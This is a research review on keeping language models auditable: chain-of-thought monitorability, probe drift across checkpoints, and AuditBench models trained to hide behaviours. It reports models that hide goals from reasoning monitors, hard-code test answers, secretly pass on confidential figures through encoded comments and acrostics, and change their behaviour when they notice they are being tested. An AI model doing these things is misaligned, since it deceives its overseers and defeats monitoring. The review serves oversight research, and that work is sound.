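Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved office work, operating graphical interfaces, and some science and engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

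*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two other cases. In one, a separate error affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training; in the other, graders had seen the reasoning of the older Opus 4. Redwood Research is worried by these failures mainly because more capable models will require more careful development.

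OpenAI accidentally graded models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, which provides some evidence about the effect of such grading. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. It also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score.

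According to the review, this is moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but a narrow one could go unnoticed. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected traces, and the grader marked those traces down. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning. The average score would stay the same, but developers would lose an important warning sign.

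In one experiment, Guan and colleagues deliberately penalized reasoning that mentioned any of three topics, but monitorability fell in only one of their 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect the effect was small because the topics rarely came up during training. Stable average monitorability therefore makes broad damage unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that a model still mentions rare and important things.

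### Other ordinary causes

Several other parts of ordinary training could make reasoning less informative:

- **Grading the final answer.** A model that learns to avoid a topic in its answers may also avoid it in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues and Redwood Research both cite experiments in which pressure on outputs spread to the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this has affected Claude models more than the accidental grading did.
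- **Learning from older models' reasoning.** Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic fine-tuned it on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of those had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this habit carries over.
- **Staying close to the starting model.** Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. A team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. With the penalty, the reasoning did not match what the model did. Without it, the reasoning did match. The penalty may have kept the reasoning similar to the original model's while the reward changed the actions, but two runs can't establish this.
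- **Random drift.** Noise in training could gradually change the language a model reasons in. Guan and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it separately.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could also train a model to produce more informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues do this without a monitor or any labels for bad behaviour. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i measures how much it helps predict its own output oᵢ:

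rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.6 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be 0, because reading the trace would reveal nothing about what the model was going to do.

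The reward has an upper limit, so training focuses on the less informative traces. A second term penalizes changes in the outputs that follow a given trace. Without it, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues applied this method to the GPT-OSS-120B model they had trained with a length penalty. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. It recovered 42% of the lost monitorability on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME.

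They also tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had not been damaged in this way. Monitors read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the final response would be safe. After training, their accuracy, averaged equally over safe and unsafe responses, improved on all three safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, the stronger monitor's accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the model also gave fewer unsafe responses after training, so the two figures come from different sets of responses.

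SORRY-Bench provides a cleaner comparison because the share of unsafe responses hardly changed. The stronger monitor's accuracy rose from 65% to 70%, and a linear probe on the model's activations improved from 69% to 74%. The training therefore made the information easier to find in the model's activations as well as in its writing.

Part of the benefit may come from longer reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues trained the original GPT-OSS-120B this way, with the looser of two limits on how far its outputs could change, its average GPQA-Diamond trace grew from 71 to 115 sentences. Developers who want short reasoning may not accept that increase.

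### Training models to acknowledge influences

Fu and colleagues trained models more directly to write about what influenced them. They built pairs of prompts with and without an intervention, such as a suggested answer, a piece of medical evidence or an incentive to deceive. They then tried three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** A copy of the model received extra guidance and wrote traces that explained how it had used or rejected the intervention. The model then trained on these traces without seeing the guidance.
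- **Reinforcement learning.** The model received 4 points when its answer followed the intervention and its reasoning openly said so. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true and received 0 if neither was.
- **Self-distillation.** The model wrote its own traces, and a frozen copy with extra guidance supplied a target for each token.

The researchers tested three models with three monitors on 12 tasks not used in training. The table gives scores from the monitor GPT-OSS-120B. Each score is the lower bound on the detection rate multiplied by the true-negative rate on prompts with the intervention.

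| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. The gains varied widely. Mistral started lowest and improved most with this monitor, while reinforcement learning barely changed Qwen3.5-9B.

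The choice of bound can reverse the result on a single task. When Qwen3.5-4B received suggested answers to logic questions, self-distillation raised the upper-bound score by 0.12 but lowered the score for the other bound by 0.06. Using only Guan and colleagues' original formula would have shown a clear improvement.

In one example, the prompt describes a VPN app that collects its users' data and warns that downloads may fall unless the developer advertises privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it had to refuse to deceive users, then advertised privacy anyway. After each kind of training, it still advertised privacy, but its reasoning linked that choice to the pressure for downloads. Monitors detected the pressure's influence much more reliably, although the model's behaviour was no better.

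The reinforcement-learning reward might make the model's behaviour worse, because a model receives 4 points for giving in to an incentive to deceive and admitting it, but none for ignoring the incentive. A developer using this method would need to check that the model doesn't become easier to influence.

This method also relies on a grader that sees the reasoning, which developers usually try to avoid. The model could learn to mention an intervention because doing so earns points, whether or not the intervention affected the answer. Fu and colleagues used different models for the training grader and the final tests, so the gains aren't limited to one monitor. They caution that higher scores don't establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

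Anwar and colleagues trained with only one random seed. They tested only intervention tasks, so the method might not help a monitor detect cheating on an impossible coding task. They also leave open whether their gains would survive later training. If a developer improved a model's reasoning and then resumed reinforcement learning with a length penalty, the improvement could disappear.

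## How to track auditability between checkpoints

To find out whether a training choice has made a model harder to audit, a developer needs to take the same measurements before and after the change. No standard set of measurements exists, but the experiments on probes, features, circuits and written reasoning suggest what to measure and which controls to use.

### What to measure

The developer first stores a fixed set of prompts, which should include benign prompts that resemble real traffic, labelled examples of each property that matters, and ordinary text for testing features. The developer should also store the exact input the model receives, because an update can change more than the weights. When Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the newer model's chat format added a default block of system text. Running the new weights with both formats would show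 how much of a change comes from the format.

The table shows which kind of change each measure detects.

| Measure | Change it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a frozen probe | The old probe ranks prompts less accurately | Scores that shift together |
| AUROC of a refitted probe | The layer has lost linearly readable information | Information that the model has stopped using |
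| False-positive rate at the live threshold | Benign scores have shifted or spread out | A fall in the share of harmful prompts caught |
| Feature survival in a frozen SAE | Old features fire on different text | New features that the dictionary lacks |
| Faithfulness of one or two known circuits | Other components now do part of the task | Changes in any other behaviour |
| Monitorability | The reasoning contains less evidence about behaviour | Anything the model does without writing about it |

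Alongside AUROC, developers should record the share of positive examples a frozen probe catches at the false-positive rate they use. In Duan's benchmark, the median AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014 after updates, but the median share of high-stakes prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. Each test set had only about 150 negative examples, so any single figure at a 1% rate is rough.

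For circuits, the developer should both test the old circuit and repeat the search, and record how strongly the circuit affects the output as well as which components it contains.

Monitorability scores can be compared between checkpoints only if the monitor stays the same. Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, while OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to test GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't measure progress by comparing scores from the two documents. OpenAI ran the same monitor on Astra and its predecessor to compare them.

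Not every measure has to be repeated after every change to the model. Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after fine-tuning. Probes and false-positive rates are quick enough to check after quantization too, while the slower measures could wait until a checkpoint is a candidate for release.

### Controls

Some variation between checkpoints doesn't come from the training choice. Shire and Kim trained five versions of each probe to average out chance differences between them, as did Duan. When Shire and Kim ran identical Mistral-7B weights on two types of GPU, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. Developers can run the same test to check that they won't mistake a change in hardware for a change in the model.

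A text-only baseline shows how much information a probe adds beyond the wording of the prompt. A probe that barely beats the baseline, as one of Tsatsos's did on OR-Bench, could remain stable across updates while providing little information about the model. For written reasoning, the equivalent baseline is a monitor that sees only the model's actions and final answer. The reasoning is valuable to the extent that giving it to the monitor improves detection.

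Comparing models at the same reasoning effort shows how monitorable each one is for a user of that setting, while comparing them at the same reasoning length shows how much of a decline in monitorability comes from brevity. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less monitorable on almost every evaluation. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three evaluations but remained on two. In one of those two, a patient's own opinion influenced the model's diagnosis, but the reasoning gave an explanation that appeared independent of that opinion.

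To attribute a change to one training choice, the developer has to train models that differ only in that choice. For example, a team could start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and run reinforcement learning three times with a length penalty and three times without. If the penalty had no effect, all three penalized models would score below all three others only 1 time in 20. With one run of each kind, the penalized model would score lower half the time by chance.

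Finally, the stored prompts must stay out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one public safety dataset and 2,243 from another because the prompts appeared word for word in their test sets. A developer who trains on public data could therefore easily contaminate a test made from public prompts.

### How many prompts to use

Suppose a probe's true false-positive rate is 1%, and the developer tests it on 1,000 benign prompts that were not used to set the threshold. The expected number of false alarms is 10, with a standard deviation of

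√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

Counts of 7 or 13 are therefore unremarkable. A reasonable rule is to investigate when the count reaches 17, just over two standard deviations above 10.

| True false-positive rate after the update | Expected false alarms | Chance of reaching 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1.5% | 15 | 34% |
| 2% | 20 | 78% |
| 3% | 30 | over 99% |

The test usually detects a doubling but misses a rise to 1.5% about two times in three. Detecting the smaller rise with 80% probability takes about 3,500 prompts.

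Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt, on the same prompts, provides more information than comparing their totals. Suppose false alarms rise from 10 to 15. If the original 10 remain and 5 more appear, all 5 changes are new alarms, which would happen once in 32 times if alarms were equally likely to appear or disappear. If instead 7 disappear and 12 appear, the total is still 15, but under the same assumption at least 12 of the 19 changes would be new alarms 18% of the time. The developer should therefore keep the score of every prompt, which Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check also requires.

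Tracking more probes makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 probes and the rule above, the chance of at least one needless investigation per release would be 41% if the probes' errors were independent. The developer could avoid most of these investigations by checking each alarm on a second set of benign prompts reserved for that purpose.

The rate at which a probe misses harmful prompts needs a separate test. If a probe catches 80% of harmful prompts, the rate measured on a sample of 400 has a standard deviation of two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a fall to 78%.

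Monitorability tests often have much smaller samples, because models rarely misbehave. OpenAI excludes a result from its outcome tests if the behaviour occurred fewer than three times. That minimum is low, since with three instances the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In one test of whether models ask for confirmation, Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed. Guan and colleagues also test harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, partly because these tests still provide data when misbehaviour becomes rare.

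### Whether the measures predict a successful audit

All these measures test for something the developer has already chosen. In a full audit, the auditor may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* tests this harder task with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

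The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Combining the 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

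An investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The training method had a large effect on how often the agent's audits succeeded. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had supervised fine-tuning against confession, but only 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had KTO. These groups differ in both what they learned from and how they were trained against confession, so the gap isn't due to documents alone. Among models with the supervised fine-tuning, an agent limited to ordinary chat succeeded in 40.2% of audits of those trained on documents and about 34% for those trained on demonstrations.

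The best tool widened the gap. It used a second language model to write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as a chat. With this tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had been trained on documents and given supervised fine-tuning against confession. This makes sense because continuing a document resembles their training. A tool's success can therefore depend on how well it matches the way the model learned a behaviour.

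Tools that read or change activations also gave mixed results. On the same group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that were trained on demonstrations and given supervised fine-tuning not to confess, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO. A developer who tested these tools only on the easiest group would overestimate them.

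### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

AuditBench also tested the tools on their own, either by giving a tool's output directly to a language model and asking it to guess the behaviour, or by checking whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which AuditBench calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes didn't use a helpful tool. In two thirds of the audits where it had to write its own openings for text completion, it never called the tool. Other tools distracted it. Steering a model's activations toward honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The agent's overall success rate was 22.3% with the steering tool and 35.5% without it.

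An agent can also see relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that hard-coded the answers to test cases. The agents auditing it saw SAE features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but they asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another case, SAE features about regulation and criticism of government helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

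The measures in a tracking protocol resemble tests of tools in isolation. A working probe or a stable feature dictionary shows that evidence is available, but an auditor still has to find and interpret it. An auditor might also discover a behaviour by asking good questions, even when every old probe has stopped working.

Nobody seems to have tested whether changes in these measures predict changes in audit success. Researchers could plant the same behaviours in successive checkpoints, adjust the training until each behaviour was equally strong in every checkpoint, and audit them all with the same agent. With 14 behaviours and 16 audits of each, random variation between audits alone would give a checkpoint's success rate a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points. For the difference between two checkpoints, the standard deviation would be up to 4.7 points, so the experiment could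 detect a fall of 10 points but not one of 3. Researchers would need many checkpoints to find out which measures predict such falls.

### What planted behaviours show about ordinary training

AuditBench's success rates are unlikely to carry over to ordinary models. AuditBench taught its models each behaviour with a narrow set of examples, and warns that this may leave clearer traces than the more diffuse training that produces unintended behaviours. That would make its models unusually easy to audit. But it also trained them to deny the behaviour, which routine training doesn't normally do, and this could make them unusually hard to audit.

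The comparisons between training methods are more informative, because the base model and the list of behaviours stay the same. They support the view in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how a model acquires a behaviour affects how easily auditors find it. They don't show that ordinary preference tuning makes models harder to audit, because the KTO training specifically rewarded concealment and the main results come from a single base model.

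### What developers report now

Developers already publish some comparisons between releases, mostly in the system cards for new models. OpenAI's card for Astra breaks down monitorability by evaluation, by reasoning length, and by whether the monitor sees the reasoning, the actions or both. Astra was more monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only the actions.

According to the card, some scores should not be taken at face value. In one sabotage test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra got a higher action-only score because it hid the figures less well, not because it was more open.

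OpenAI also tracks how well a model can control its reasoning on request, for example by using only lowercase letters. For reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with this ability could make its reasoning less trustworthy, even if it doesn't normally do so. The ability grew markedly during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. Measurements during training can reveal this kind of change, which a single test before release would miss. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it wasn't any significant direct grading of the reasoning.

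In response, OpenAI has promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment generalizes. It did not say what the limit is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the results show the importance of auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

Anthropic uses such methods in its own assessments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses showed the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. The model also sometimes thought it was being tested without saying so in writing. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers a review process before internal deployment and evaluations of how the company monitors internal use.

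Anthropic has also compared several models on a measure based on their internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator found that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure is also ambiguous for tracking auditability, because it could rise if the model becomes more aware or if the tools get better at detecting its awareness.

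Outside evaluators often lack the access they need for such comparisons. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, because it couldn't read that model's reasoning.

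Published reports contain much more about behaviour and written reasoning than about whether a probe or feature dictionary from one release still works on the next. Outside reviewers have started to examine these reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google. A short standard table of before-and-after measurements would make such comparisons easier.

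### Costs and the risk of training to the test

Probes are well worth tracking wherever a deployed system relies on them. Running a few thousand stored prompts through a new checkpoint takes little computation, and the existing labels can be reused to refit a probe. If the old probe fails because the information has moved, realignment may repair it without new labels.

Full audits take far more compute than the other measures. Testing all 56 AuditBench models with all 13 sets of tools takes 11,648 audits. At 25,000 tokens per audit, the agent alone would write about 290 million. Developers could reserve full audits for major releases and for checkpoints where one of the other measures has changed. They should also audit a few checkpoints where none has changed, to learn how often those measures miss a problem.

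The more serious risk is that a measure stops being informative once developers optimize for it, which can happen even if nobody adds it to the training reward. Suppose a team has ten checkpoints, each with a true false-positive rate of 1%, and releases the one with the fewest false alarms on 1,000 prompts. That checkpoint would typically show only about five false alarms instead of the expected ten, so the rate would appear to have halved purely by chance. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would correct the error.

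Repeatedly adjusting a training recipe until a particular probe or monitor gives a good score could do lasting damage to auditability. The model may improve on the tracked properties while other properties become harder to detect. A firm lower limit on monitorability, like the one OpenAI has promised, gives developers a reason to act on a decline but also a reason to tune their models to the test. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update treats this kind of contamination as a risk in its own right.

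Keeping some measures out of development reduces the danger. A separate team could hold back prompts, monitors and whole properties, and report results on them only after the developers have chosen a checkpoint. Developers may still train for monitorability directly, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues did with some success. The score used in training is then no longer independent evidence, so the developers need to test the model with monitors and tasks that were not used in training.
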